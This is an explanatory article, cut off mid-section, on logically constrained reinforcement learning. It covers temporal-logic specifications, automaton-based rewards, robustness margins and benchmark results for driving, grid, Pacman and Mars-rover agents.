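# Logically constrained reinforcement learning: training agents with feedback on whether they obey formal constraints

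## What it means to give a learning agent feedback on logical constraints

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Logically constrained reinforcement learning adds a requirement, such as "never exceed the speed limit", written in a formal language. During training, a checking program compares the agent's behaviour with the requirement and returns the result to the agent as a reward, a penalty or a separate cost. Any such signal is compliance feedback. Much of the work concerns robots and vehicles, where a requirement often covers a whole stretch of behaviour, such as getting to the depot without ever speeding on the way. Such requirements are awkward to express as one number per step.

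### The trouble with a speeding penalty

Suppose a delivery car must drive one kilometre to a depot on a road with a 50 km/h limit. The usual reward function gives a reward for arriving, a small penalty for each second on the road, and a larger penalty for each second above the limit. Published reward functions differ in how they penalise speeding. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a benchmark for driving agents, subtracts a flat 0.1 whenever speed exceeds the limit. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) squares the relative excess, so the penalty in a 50 km/h zone is a hundred times as large at 100 km/h as at 55. It then adds the result to the other terms of a sum with seven weights.

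If arrival gives 10 points and each second subtracts 0.1, a trip at 50 km/h takes 72 seconds and scores 2.8 points. At 80 km/h it takes 45 seconds and scores 5.5, before any speeding penalty. A flat penalty of 0.08 per second cuts that to 1.9, less than the score for legal driving. But at 100 km/h the trip takes only 36 seconds and scores 3.5 after the same penalty, which is more than legal driving. The squared penalty fixes this, but close to the limit it shrinks faster than the time saved, so with a weight of 1 per second, every speed between 50 and 55 km/h scores higher than legal driving. A larger weight narrows that band but never eliminates it.

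The weight sets a trade-off between seconds and violations, but it doesn't encode the 50 that the rule specifies. *Position* (2025), which argues for explicit constraints in deep learning generally, also objects that a penalty coefficient sets a trade-off without specifying the level the designer wants, and that a value that works on one task may fail on the next.

So designers tune the reward. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications and contacted some of their authors. All eight author teams who described their process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Of the nine reward functions for which Knox and colleagues could make the comparison, seven scored a crash halfway to the destination above staying parked. The practice continues in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed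 Autonomous Driving* (2026), which attributes its traffic-rule rewards to "empirical fine-tuning".

Tuning a reward by hand can leave an agent breaking the rule or make it too cautious. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adjustments* (2021), a car with a modified reward climbed its hill but broke the speed cap on the way. In *DriveMind* (2025), agents that received only penalties settled at speeds near zero, and a reward with large safety penalties produced overcautious driving. A fixed penalty can also work. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) reports one, found by a grid search over settings, that kept a simulated four-legged robot within its limits throughout learning. A method that adapted the weights during training did better still, with almost no violations and as much forward speed as a robot trained on speed alone. The main objections to hand-tuned penalties are therefore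 that they take effort to tune and that a designer can learn what rule a weight enforces only by training an agent and watching it.

### The learning problem

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2019), in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, write it as

$$M = (S, A, s_0, P, AP, L).$$

Here $S$ is the set of states, $A$ the set of actions, $s_0$ the starting state, and $P(s' \mid s, a)$ the probability of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The last two items concern labels, discussed below. For the car, a state might hold position and speed, and the actions might be degrees of throttle and brake. The next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the car reached the current state.

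A policy is the agent's rule for acting. In its simplest form it picks one action in each state:

$$\pi : S \to A.$$

One run under a policy produces a trace, the sequence of states that the car passes through. The learner's aim is a policy with the highest expected return, meaning the sum of rewards along the trace, with later rewards counting for less:

$$U^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \gamma^n R(s_n, \pi(s_n)) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big].$$

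The discount factor $\gamma$ is usually just below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and one step per second, the 10 points at the depot are worth 4.85 at the start of the legal 72-second trip and 6.36 at the start of the 45-second one. Discounting therefore adds to the car's incentive to speed, even if the designer set no penalty for time.

Q-learning finds a good policy without knowing $P$. It keeps a table with an entry $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action, an estimate of the return from taking $a$ in $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every step it corrects one entry:

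$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \mu\big[R(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big].$$

The bracket compares the old estimate with a fresher one, the reward just received plus the discounted best entry for the next state. The learning rate $\mu$ sets how far the entry moves toward the fresher estimate. Suppose the entry is 2, the reward is −0.1 and the best next entry is 3. The fresher estimate is then 2.87, and with $\mu = 0.5$ the entry rises to about 2.44. The table converges if there are finitely many states and actions, the learning rate meets mild conditions, and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Choosing the action with the highest entry in each state is then an optimal policy, but only for the reward the designer wrote down. When states are continuous, a neural network replaces the table and the guarantee no longer holds.

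The reward $R(s,a)$ depends only on the current state and action. Whether an agent obeys the constraint "pass the weighbridge before entering the depot" also depends on where it has been, so the reward cannot express this constraint unless the state includes some memory of the past. An automaton, a small machine that tracks progress through a logical formula, can supply that memory.

### Writing the rule as a formula

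A formula refers to labels, which are statements such as "speeding", "depot" or "weighed" that are true or false in each state. $AP$ is the set of labels, and the map $L$ assigns to each state the labels that are true there. In *Towards Verifiable and Safe Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate, 2019), the agent observes the labels of its current state but does not know $L$, so it must drive to find out where the depot is.

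Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines labels into requirements over time. Its grammar is short:

$$\varphi ::= \text{true} \mid a \mid \varphi \wedge \varphi \mid \neg\varphi \mid \bigcirc\varphi \mid \varphi \,\mathcal{U}\, \varphi.$$

In this grammar $a$ is a label, $\wedge$ is "and", $\neg$ is "not", and $\bigcirc$ is "at the next step". The formula $\varphi_1 \,\mathcal{U}\, \varphi_2$, "$\varphi_1$ until $\varphi_2$", holds on a trace if $\varphi_2$ becomes true at some step and $\varphi_1$ is true at every step before it. Two abbreviations do most of the work in practice. "Eventually" is $\Diamond\varphi = \text{true} \,\mathcal{U}\, \varphi$, and "always" is $\Box\varphi = \neg\Diamond\neg\varphi$. The car's orders become

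$$\Box \neg \text{speeding} \,\wedge\, \Diamond \text{depot},$$

and the weighbridge rule becomes $\neg\text{depot} \,\mathcal{U}\, \text{weighed}$. There are no weights to tune.

A trace either meets the formula or breaks it. A policy produces different traces by chance, so it has a satisfaction probability, $\Pr(s_0^{\pi} \models \varphi)$. Hasanbeig and colleagues define a policy as satisfying a formula if this probability is above zero, so even a policy that complies in one run in a thousand would count. The probability itself is more informative, and their method tries to maximise it.

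The car's orders combine two kinds of requirement. $\Box\neg\text{speeding}$ is a safety requirement, meaning that something bad must never happen. A single moment over the limit violates it permanently, and a checker can report the violation at that step. $\Diamond\text{depot}$ is a liveness requirement, meaning that something good must eventually happen. A finite trace can confirm it but never refute it, since a car still on the road might yet arrive. A requirement to return to the depot repeatedly, $\Box\Diamond\text{depot}$, is harder still to check, because no finite trace can confirm or refute it. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, combine all of these in one example, an office robot that must keep visiting two offices forever, must never enter the conference room while it is busy, and must reach the break room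 at least once. Training runs are finite, so a designer who wants feedback on a liveness requirement has to decide how much to reward partial progress. Feedback on safety alone is not enough, because a car that stays parked obeys the speed limit without ever reaching the depot.

Many engineering requirements come with quantities and deadlines. Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced signal temporal logic (STL) for these. Its basic statements are inequalities over real-valued signals, and its operators carry time limits. With speed $v$ in km/h, distance to the depot $d$ in metres, and time in seconds, the orders could read

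$$\Box_{[0,120]}(50 - v \ge 0) \,\wedge\, \Diamond_{[0,120]}(2 - d \ge 0).$$

The car must keep to the limit for two minutes and come within two metres of the depot in that time. The deadline lets the checker detect a failure to arrive at second 120. The checker can also grade the speed part of the formula, because $50 - v$ is a number. A trip with a top speed of 46 km/h passes with a margin of +4, and one with a top speed of 53 km/h fails with a margin of −3. The STL literature calls this signed margin robustness.

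### Two jobs, and three meanings of "robustness"

Qian and Mitsch (2023), in *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons for using logically constrained reinforcement learning. It gives the agent feedback on compliance during training (in their case, compliance with a shield, a component that blocks unsafe actions), and it offers a way to measure robustness during operation. Their test task resembles the depot run: a simulated car should drive as fast as it can along a road whose limit changes from 50 to 80 to 40 and back to 50 km/h. The standard reward has four hand-weighted penalties, for slowness, energy use, jerk and speeding. They replaced the speeding penalty with a score from a formal model. Such a score changes the policy during training, and once learning is over, an operator or a monitoring program can still read it as a measure of robustness.

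What the gauge shows depends on the meaning of "robustness", and researchers use the word for three different things.

One sense of robustness is the margin on a single trace, or recorded run, which Fainekos and Pappas (2009) worked out for a close relative of signal temporal logic (STL) in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*. If a signal must stay above 3 and its value is 5, the margin is 2. Averaging margins over several runs can mislead. If nine runs each exceed a speed limit by 1 km/h and one stays 20 km/h below it, the average margin is +1.1 km/h, even though nine of the ten runs break the rule. For this reason, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, maximise the satisfaction probability rather than the average margin.

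Another measure is tolerance of disturbance, which is a property of the policy and the machine together. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, define it as the largest set of deviations, such as changes in mass, wind, sensor error or steering error, under which every possible run still meets the formula. It is measured by the size of the deviations, so a margin in km/h does not automatically convert into it. For example, if the car travels 10 per cent faster than its speedometer shows, a reading of 46 km/h means a true speed of 50.6 km/h, which breaks a 50 km/h limit despite the apparent margin of 4 km/h.

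People also call a policy robust when it performs well under changed conditions, typically in the real world after training in a simulator. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a simulated racing car that has to stay between two boundaries and under a speed limit. The trained controller obeys both constraints in the normal simulator, but with different multipliers on steering and speed, it drives erratically and crosses a boundary. The multipliers represent differences between the simulator and the road, so robustness to changed conditions can be treated as a question of tolerance, but only for changes included as parameters.

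An operator who asks how close the car is to breaking the rule mostly wants to know its tolerance, but a signal temporal logic (STL) checker computes the margin.

### Four ways to give the feedback

*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) lists the roles that temporal logic has played in reinforcement learning as task language, source of reward, shaping signal and external controller. On the narrower matter of how the result of the check should reach the learner, there are four main positions:

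- Reward the agent when an automaton built from the formula accepts its behaviour, so that a higher return goes with a higher probability of satisfying the formula.
- Reward the margin, so that the learner gets a graded signal even on runs that fail.
- Derive the feedback from a model of the machine that a theorem prover has verified, as Qian and Mitsch do, so that the score for an action reflects where the action can lead.
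- Keep the constraint apart from the reward, as a cost with its own limit or as a shield, which is the approach of *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (2026), where STL requirements such as periodic recharging must hold throughout training and not just in the finished policy.

The positions can overlap. Bozkurt and colleagues, for example, build an automaton from an STL formula and take the reward from its acceptance condition.

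### History: where the name comes from

Research on logically constrained reinforcement learning goes back at least to Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014). In *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, they translated an LTL formula into a Rabin automaton, whose acceptance condition lists states that a run must keep visiting and states that it must eventually stop visiting. They gave a positive reward for the first kind of state and a negative reward for the second, and their algorithm estimated the transition probabilities as it ran. They proved that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability one, any reward-maximising learner will find such a policy, provided the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the penalty is large enough. For formulas that no policy can satisfy with certainty, they gave case studies, including one on a traffic network,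 but no theorem. Fu and Topcu (2014), in *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints*, also learned a model. They showed that after finitely many steps, with high probability, the policy's probability of satisfying the formula is within a chosen distance of the best possible.

The name first appeared in January 2018, in *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2018). The researchers dropped the model of transition probabilities and applied Q-learning directly. They also replaced the Rabin automaton with a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which has a simpler acceptance condition. They sought to maximize the probability of satisfying the constraint, even when it could not be satisfied with certainty. On their examples, the method needed about a tenth as many iterations as earlier approaches.

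Hasanbeig and colleagues use "constrained" to mean that the formula constrains the search for a policy, by steering exploration towards the part of the MDP that matters for the formula. Their longer 2019 paper distinguishes this from the constrained MDP, a standard framework that keeps an objective and a constraint separate. In their method, satisfying the formula is the whole objective. Qian and Mitsch use the term more loosely, for an ordinary goal reward with a formally derived penalty added.

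## Rewarding the agent when an automaton accepts its behaviour

When satisfying the formula is the whole objective, the designer needs a reward whose expected total is highest for the policy most likely to satisfy it. Giving one point at the end of each compliant run might work for a trip to the depot, but a robot that must patrol for ever never reaches the end of a run. Even on a finite task, a single late reward gives the learner little feedback. Hasanbeig and colleagues instead reward the agent during the run, whenever an automaton built from the formula makes progress towards acceptance. The designer writes the formula and supplies the labels, and an ordinary learning algorithm finds the policy.

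Take a robot on a grid that must visit area A and area B again and again and never enter area C:

$$\Box\Diamond A \,\wedge\, \Box\Diamond B \,\wedge\, \Box\neg C.$$

### From the formula to an automaton

An automaton reads the labels of one environment state at a time and moves between a finite number of states of its own. The type that Hasanbeig and colleagues use is a generalised Büchi automaton,

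$$N = (Q, q_0, \Sigma, \mathcal{F}, \Delta),$$

where $Q$ is the set of automaton states, $q_0$ the starting state, $\Sigma$ the possible combinations of labels and $\Delta$ the transitions. The last ingredient, $\mathcal{F} = \{F_1, \dots, F_f\}$, is a list of accepting sets, each of which contains one or more automaton states. The automaton accepts an infinite run if the run visits every accepting set infinitely often.

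Three automaton states are enough for the patrol: "at A", "at B" and "elsewhere". Label A leads to "at A", and label B leads to "at B". The automaton has no transition for label C, so a run that touches C fails. The two accepting sets are $F_A$, which contains "at A", and $F_B$, which contains "at B". A run that keeps returning to both sets satisfies the formula.

Deterministic Büchi automata can't capture some formulas, such as $\Diamond\Box\,\text{depot}$, which requires the car to reach the depot at some point and stay there for ever. While the car is in the depot, an automaton that has read only the past can't determine whether the car will leave again. Unrestricted non-determinism doesn't work in a random environment either, because the right choice could depend on chance events that haven't happened yet.

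The states of a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA) are divided into an initial part $Q_N$ and an accepting part $Q_D$, which contains all the accepting sets. A run that enters $Q_D$ never leaves it, and from each state there, every combination of labels leads to exactly one next state. In the construction that Hasanbeig and colleagues chose, the initial part is deterministic too, so the only free choices are the jumps from $Q_N$ to $Q_D$. These jumps, called epsilon-transitions, change the automaton's state without reading a label.

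For $\Diamond\Box\,\text{depot}$, the initial part has one state, where the automaton can remain wherever the car drives. An epsilon-transition leads to an accepting state, which the automaton can stay in only while the label "depot" is true. Taking this transition amounts to guessing that the car will never leave the depot again. If the car does leave, the run can no longer succeed. The method treats the transition as an extra action alongside throttle and brake, so the agent learns by trial and error when to take it.

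Sadigh and colleagues had used a deterministic Rabin automaton, which involves no guesses but can be much larger. Hasanbeig and colleagues compare the sizes for a formula with $n$ temporal operators in the 2023 journal version of their work. If no "until" occurs inside an "always", an LDBA of size $2^{O(n)}$ exists, while the Rabin automaton can reach $2^{2^{O(n)}}$. Outside that fragment, the worst case is doubly exponential for both. Size matters because a table-based learner has to try every action in every combination of environment state and automaton state.

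### Pairing each environment state with an automaton state

The combinations form a new decision process, the product MDP. Its states are pairs $(s, q)$. When the agent takes action $a$ in $(s,q)$, two things happen:

$$s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s, a), \qquad q' = \Delta(q, L(s')).$$

The environment moves randomly as before, and the automaton then moves according to the new state's labels. An epsilon-action changes $q$ but not $s$.

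This pairing gives the agent the memory that the weighbridge rule in the delivery example requires, because it turns a condition on the whole history into a condition on the current pair. The same stretch of road now appears twice, once for a car that still has to pass the weighbridge and once for a car that has passed it, so the policy can choose different actions in the two cases.

To write out the whole product in advance, one would need the transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't have. It doesn't need them. The program keeps one extra item in memory, the current automaton state. After each move it reads the labels, looks up the next automaton state and corrects the table entry for the pair it has just left. Hasanbeig and colleagues call this tracking the product "on the fly". The complete loop is short:

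1. Start an episode in $(s_0, q_0)$.
2. Choose an action, usually the one with the highest entry in the table and occasionally a random one.
3. Observe the new state, read its labels and advance the automaton.
4. Pay the reward and update the table by the Q-learning rule.
5. End the episode if the automaton has reached a dead end or the step limit has run out.

### Which visits pay

The obvious reward would be one point for every visit to an accepting set. Under that rule, a robot that settled in area A would collect points for ever without going near B. The accepting frontier closes this loophole. It is a list $\mathbb{A}$ of the accepting sets that are still due, and only a visit to a set on the list earns anything:

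$$R = \begin{cases} r_p & \text{if the new automaton state } q' \text{ is in a set on } \mathbb{A},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

After a paid visit, the program strikes that set off the list. If it was the only one left, the program refills the list with all the accepting sets except the one just visited. With $r_p = 1$, a robot that visits A, A, B, B and A earns 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1:

| Visit | Due before the visit | Reward | Due after the visit |
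|---|---|---|---|
| A | A, B | 1 | B |
| A | B | 0 | B |
| B | B | 1 | A |
| B | A | 0 | A |
| A | A | 1 | B |

A robot that keeps alternating between the areas earns reward without limit, while one that stays in A earns a single point. Entering C carries no direct penalty, but it ends the run and so forfeits all later reward, which is the largest possible loss for an agent that could have patrolled forever.

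Read literally, the refilling rule in the 2018 and 2019 papers leaves the list empty when the automaton has only one accepting set, so the agent would be rewarded once and never again. The 2023 version adds a condition that keeps the set on the list.

The learner must also be able to tell what is due. In the three-state patrol automaton above, a robot in the "elsewhere" state may be due at A or at B, and the best direction to drive depends on which. This contradicts Hasanbeig and colleagues' proposition that the frontier depends only on the current automaton state. One remedy is to store the frontier alongside the automaton state. Another is to choose an automaton whose states already record what is due. The automaton that Hasanbeig and colleagues drew for this formula does this, with two states that apply when the robot is due at B and a third that applies when it is due at A.

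### Why the best-paid policy should be the most compliant one

The argument in the 2023 version rests on an unusual discount. Hasanbeig and colleagues discount only when the agent receives a reward, by a factor $\eta$ just below 1, and leave the steps in between undiscounted. A run that satisfies the formula receives infinitely many rewards, which add up to

$$r_p(1 + \eta + \eta^2 + \dots) = \frac{r_p}{1-\eta}.$$

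A run that fails receives some finite number $J$ of rewards before its income stops, and these add up to $r_p(1-\eta^J)/(1-\eta)$. The expected return of a policy $\pi$ is therefore

$$U^{\pi} = \frac{r_p}{1-\eta}\Big[\Pr(\text{satisfied}) + \sum_{\rho\ \text{fails}} \Pr(\rho)\,\big(1-\eta^{J_\rho}\big)\Big].$$

As $\eta$ approaches 1, the return from any given failing run shrinks towards zero relative to that from a satisfying run. With $r_p = 1$ and $\eta = 0.95$, a satisfying run has a return of 20 and a run that fails after three rewarded visits has a return of 2.85, or 14 per cent as much. With $\eta = 0.99$, the figures are 100 and 2.97, or 3 per cent. Hasanbeig and colleagues conclude that for some discount close enough to 1, the policy with the highest return also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula. How close the discount must be depends on the environment, which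 the designer usually doesn't know.

The discount also removes the delivery car's incentive to speed to get a reward earlier. If only steps that earn a reward count towards the discount, a 72-second trip and a 45-second trip to the depot have the same value. The drawback is that the agent has no reason to hurry.

The same formula turns the return into a probability. At the optimum, and for $\eta$ near 1,

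$$\Pr{}_{\max}(s \models \varphi) \approx \frac{1-\eta}{r_p}\, U^{*}(s).$$

If the highest table entry for the starting state is 19.2, with $r_p = 1$ and $\eta = 0.95$, the estimated chance of satisfying the formula is 0.96. A hand-tuned sum of bonuses and penalties can't be converted into a probability this way, since 19.2 points on the usual driving reward could come from a fast illegal trip or a slow legal one. The best argument for the method is that the learner maximises the same number the designer uses to measure compliance.

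### When no policy can satisfy the formula

If a wall cuts off area B, every policy has a satisfaction probability of zero, and a learner that maximised only that probability would have no basis for choosing among them. The frontier reward still provides one. Hasanbeig and colleagues define one failing policy as closer to satisfaction than another if its runs reach more distinct accepting sets. A robot that gets to A reaches one of the two accepting sets and a robot that never leaves its starting cell reaches none, so the first earns one more point. According to a corollary in all three versions of the work, the method converges to a closest policy in this sense.

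The measure is coarse because it only counts the sets the robot reached, ignoring how much the designer cares about each one and how close the robot came to the others. It also has no term for safety. Once the walled-off robot has collected its point for A, it can't earn any more, so driving into C doesn't lower its score. A designer who wants the robot to stay out of C even when the patrol is impossible has to ensure that some other way.

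### Estimating the satisfaction probability alongside learning

The papers of 2018 and 2019 contain a separate calculation of the satisfaction probability, which runs while the agent learns. The program counts how often action $a$ in state $s$ led to $s'$, and divides by the number of times the agent tried $a$ there. This gives an estimated transition probability $\bar P$. Each pair $(s,q)$ also carries a value between 0 and 1, which starts at 0 if $q$ is a dead end and at 1 otherwise. Whenever the agent passes through a pair, the program replaces its value:

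$$\text{PSP}(s,q) \leftarrow \max_a \sum_{(s',q')} \bar P\big((s,q),a,(s',q')\big)\,\text{PSP}(s',q').$$

If the best action in some cell has led to safe ground with value 1 in 17 of 20 tries and to a dead end in the other 3, the cell's value becomes 0.85. The agent spends its time in the parts of the environment that matter for the formula, so the updates concentrate there, whereas a conventional solver updates every state. Hasanbeig and colleagues call the result a certificate. The policy needs no model of the environment, but the certificate does, because the counts of each action's outcomes amount to a model.

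Starting the estimate at 1 can leave it too high. For example, a car heading for a permanently closed depot can park at the roadside indefinitely. The updates for that spot keep the estimate at 1, although the car will never satisfy $\Diamond\,\text{depot}$. The estimate is sound where random transitions eventually take the agent to either its goal or a dead end. The 2023 version drops the separate calculation and gets the probability from the learned returns.

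### The early experiments

All the early experiments took place in simulation, and they differ a good deal in how much a person prepared beforehand.

The smallest is the patrol task on a 5 by 5 grid, which Hasanbeig and colleagues took from Sadigh and colleagues to compare the two methods. The earlier method used a Rabin automaton with six states, which makes 150 product states, and needed 600 iterations. The new method used an LDBA with three states, which makes 75, and produced the same trajectories after 50 iterations. The smaller automaton seems to account for only a factor of about two in this twelvefold reduction. In 2023, Hasanbeig and colleagues ran their own algorithm on a version of this task with both kinds of automaton, and it converged after 500 episodes with the LDBA and 1,000 with the Rabin automaton. The original methods also differ in that Sadigh and colleagues estimated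 the transition probabilities.

The next experiment used a slippery grid of 40 by 40 cells (1,600 states). Each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.85 and otherwise to a random neighbouring cell. The robot had to visit a pre-target area, then reach the target and stay there, and it could not leave an unsafe area once it had slipped into one. After 400,000 steps over 200 episodes, the robot followed suitable paths on two maps. To test the certificate, Hasanbeig and colleagues also gave the full transition probabilities to PRISM, a model checker that calculates satisfaction probabilities directly, and its values matched those the learner had estimated from experience. On a grid like this one, slips eventually carry a waiting robot to a place that settles whether it succeeds or fails, so the match is good evidence for the calculation but doesn't test the case of the parked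 car.

For Pacman they built a small version of the game with two pieces of food and four ghosts, each of which chased Pacman with probability 0.9 and otherwise moved at random. Pacman had to eat both pieces in either order without being caught:

$$\Diamond\big[(f_1 \wedge \Diamond f_2) \vee (f_2 \wedge \Diamond f_1)\big] \,\wedge\, \Box\neg g.$$

The positions of Pacman and the ghosts make up more than 80,000 states. The agent settled on a stable winning policy after about 80,000 episodes in the 2019 paper and about 20,000 in the 2018 one. Ordinary Q-learning with a reward for winning never found such a policy. As the 2023 version points out, however, this baseline ran without the automaton, so its policy could not depend on which food Pacman had already eaten. Its failure is evidence that the task needs memory, but is little evidence of whether the frontier reward works better than another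 reward given the same memory.

*Montezuma's Revenge* is an Atari game notorious among researchers because a player must complete a long sequence of moves before scoring. DQN, a well-known deep learning agent, averaged zero points on it. Hasanbeig and colleagues trained their agent in the first room, where the player has to climb down, jump over a rolling skull, fetch a key and return to a door. The agent opened the door after 10,000 episodes, which took over a day on a desktop computer.

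They had simplified the game considerably by hand:

- They cut the 18 possible actions to the 6 that have any effect in the room.
- They extracted the objects from the screen and so reduced it to roughly 700,000 discrete states.
- They modelled the skull's position and direction as a separate cycle, and copied what the agent learned at one point of the cycle to the others.
- They wrote the order "key, then door" into the formula, having worked it out by looking at the screen.

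DQN had none of this help, so the comparison supports a narrower conclusion, that a person who knows the order of the subgoals can tell a learner this order in one line of logic, without demonstrating any moves. The 2023 version restored all 18 actions, dropped the discrete states and used a deep network. The agent then needed 400,000 episodes and more than 4,000 minutes.

### Mars, and one neural network per automaton state

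The last of the early experiments simulated a rover on two satellite images of canyons on Mars, each several hundred kilometres across. The rover could stand at any point, so the number of states was infinite and the experiment did not use a table. Hasanbeig and colleagues labelled the high ground as unsafe. Their targets were the dark streaks that some scientists took for signs of water. The simulation treated the rover as a point on the image and did not model wheels, slopes or sensors. The rover chose a compass direction and moved a random distance of up to two kilometres, or stayed roughly where it was.

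A neural network can estimate returns for points that the rover hasn't visited. The first idea was to feed one network the rover's position together with a code for the automaton state, but this performed poorly. Hasanbeig and colleagues suspected that the coding led the network to treat some automaton states as more alike than others. They therefore trained a separate network for each automaton state. When the automaton moves from $q_i$ to $q_j$, control passes from one network to the next, and the network for $q_i$ learns from the target

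$$R(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} B_{q_j}(s', a'),$$

where $B_{q_j}$ is the network for the new automaton state. Training starts with the networks nearest to acceptance and works backwards, so that the value of finishing the mission spreads to its earlier stages. They also added a small random amount to every reward, because a network whose weights all start equal may otherwise fail to learn.

In the larger canyon, the rover had to visit a safer group of targets and then a riskier one. Trained with the neural version on 7,168 recorded steps, it succeeded in 99 of 100 test runs from random starting points. A method that divided the map into small cells also reached 99 per cent, but it needed 27,886 steps and about 18 times as much computing time, and it never succeeded with two-kilometre cells. A third method reached 98 per cent after four seconds of computation, but it required a simulator that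 could be queried at any chosen point. The neural version's advantage is that it needs less data, since its success rate was no better than those of the other methods when they were well tuned.

### Continuous actions and the deep version

The rover still chose among five actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logics* (Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate, 2020) extended the method to actions that vary continuously, such as a steering angle, where a program can't compare every option. It built on DDPG, an existing algorithm that trains two networks together. The actor takes in the state and produces an action. The critic estimates the return from that action, and the algorithm adjusts the actor towards actions with higher estimates. In the new version, each automaton state has its own actor and critic, its own memory of past steps, and slowly changing copies of both networks that stabilise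 training.

The automaton in effect splits a long mission into stages. If the task is to visit $a$, then $b$, then $c$, the second actor only has to learn to reach $b$. Hasanbeig and colleagues report near-perfect success rates on another Mars task and on a cart that balances a pole, while standard reinforcement learning baselines failed. The cart's formula has the same structure as the patrol's. The cart must keep visiting the yellow and green parts of the track forever, without ever letting the pole fall or entering the red part.

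The longest mission in the 2023 version has twelve targets in a fixed order and an automaton with 13 states, and the agent learned it in 17,000 episodes. The design uses four networks per automaton state, so this mission needs 52, and the design becomes unwieldy for formulas with large automata. Hasanbeig and colleagues also acknowledge that training the networks may not find the policy that the theorem identifies, because the convergence guarantee covers only tabular learning.

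### The LCRL tool and the 2023 benchmarks

Hasanbeig and colleagues released their code as a Python package called LCRL. The user supplies a formula and an environment, and the package tracks the automaton and generates the reward. Because the method changes only the state and the reward, users can swap the learning algorithm. The 2023 benchmarks use plain Q-learning for finite tasks and three neural methods for the others.

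There are 29 benchmarks, and on most of the finite ones PRISM could calculate the true maximum probability. The learned estimates in this selection are averages over ten training runs:

| Task | Environment states | Automaton states | Learned estimate | PRISM | Episodes, LDBA / Rabin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft-style world, three items and a checkpoint in order | 100 | 5 | 0.993 ± 0.007 | 1 | 1,500 / 6,000 |
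| Noisy grid, four regions in order | 1,600 | 5 | 0.980 ± 0.016 | 1 | 6,000 / 15,000 |
| Frozen lake, one target | 1,600 | 3 | 0.969 ± 0.019 | 0.972 | 5,000 / 9,400 |
| Frozen lake, four regions in order | 400 | 6 | 0.735 ± 0.235 | 0.972 | 7,000 / timed out |
| Frozen lake, four regions in order | 1,600 | 6 | 0.947 ± 0.011 | 0.947 | 5,000 / timed out |
| Pacman, larger grid | 4,251,000 | 6 | 0.282 ± 0.049 | timed out | 180,000 / timed out |

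The LDBA has a consistent advantage over Rabin automata. On the 24 tasks that the algorithm learned with both, it needed between a fifth and three fifths as many episodes with the LDBA. On the other five tasks, the Rabin version ran out of time. Because these comparisons use the same algorithm, they are better evidence than the original 5 by 5 grid that the smaller automaton helps.

Most of the probability estimates fall within a few hundredths of the true value, but on the 400-state frozen lake the average estimate is 0.735, when the highest achievable probability is 0.972, and the runs vary widely. A low estimate could mean that some runs ended with a poor policy, or that the policy was good but its estimated return was still too low. The estimate alone can't distinguish these cases, because it comes from the same table as the policy. A designer who needs to rely on the number should run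 the finished policy many times and count the successes.

The Pacman result also qualifies the earlier "stable policy to win the game", since the estimated chance of winning is below 0.3 on both of the 2023 grids. PRISM ran out of time on these grids, so it remains unclear whether a better player could win much more often against those ghosts.

### What later work added

An agent trained with the frontier reward learns to avoid C only through episodes that end there. Even one such episode may be unacceptable for a physical robot, so Hasanbeig (2020), in *Safe and Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, adds a separate method for cautious exploration. Other researchers kept the LDBA but changed the reward or the discount. Hasanbeig and colleagues also cite work, some of it their own, in which the program infers the automaton from experience because no formula is available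 at the start.

More recent research covers a wider range of requirements. For example, Bozkurt and colleagues' 2026 reward machines extend the acceptance reward to signal temporal logic, which can specify deadlines and distances. If a car must stop within two metres of the depot, stopping three metres away and stopping three hundred metres away both fail, and acceptance alone doesn't distinguish between them.

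## Rewarding the margin by which a constraint is met

Signal temporal logic (STL) does distinguish between the two cars. With a limit of two metres, the car that stops three metres from the depot has a margin of −1, and the car that stops three hundred metres away has a margin of −298. A learner rewarded with the margin gets a higher reward for stopping closer, so it can improve before it has ever stopped within the limit.

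*Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Aksaray, Jones and colleagues, 2016) compared a policy trained on the yes-or-no verdict with one trained on the margin, each for 2,000 episodes. The simulated agent had to keep moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells of a 16-cell grid, where moves sometimes went astray. In 500 test runs, the policy trained on the verdict met the formula 73.2 per cent of the time and the one trained on the margin 93.6 per cent. In this case the margin led to more compliant runs, though a higher average margin doesn't always do so. Aksaray and colleagues explain that the margin gives partial credit to runs that almost alternate, whereas a learner given only the verdict has to search at random. On an easier task, reaching a region within seven steps, both policies succeeded almost every time. The margin therefore seems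 to help mainly by speeding up the search, and the policy trained on the verdict might have caught up with more training.

### Computing the margin

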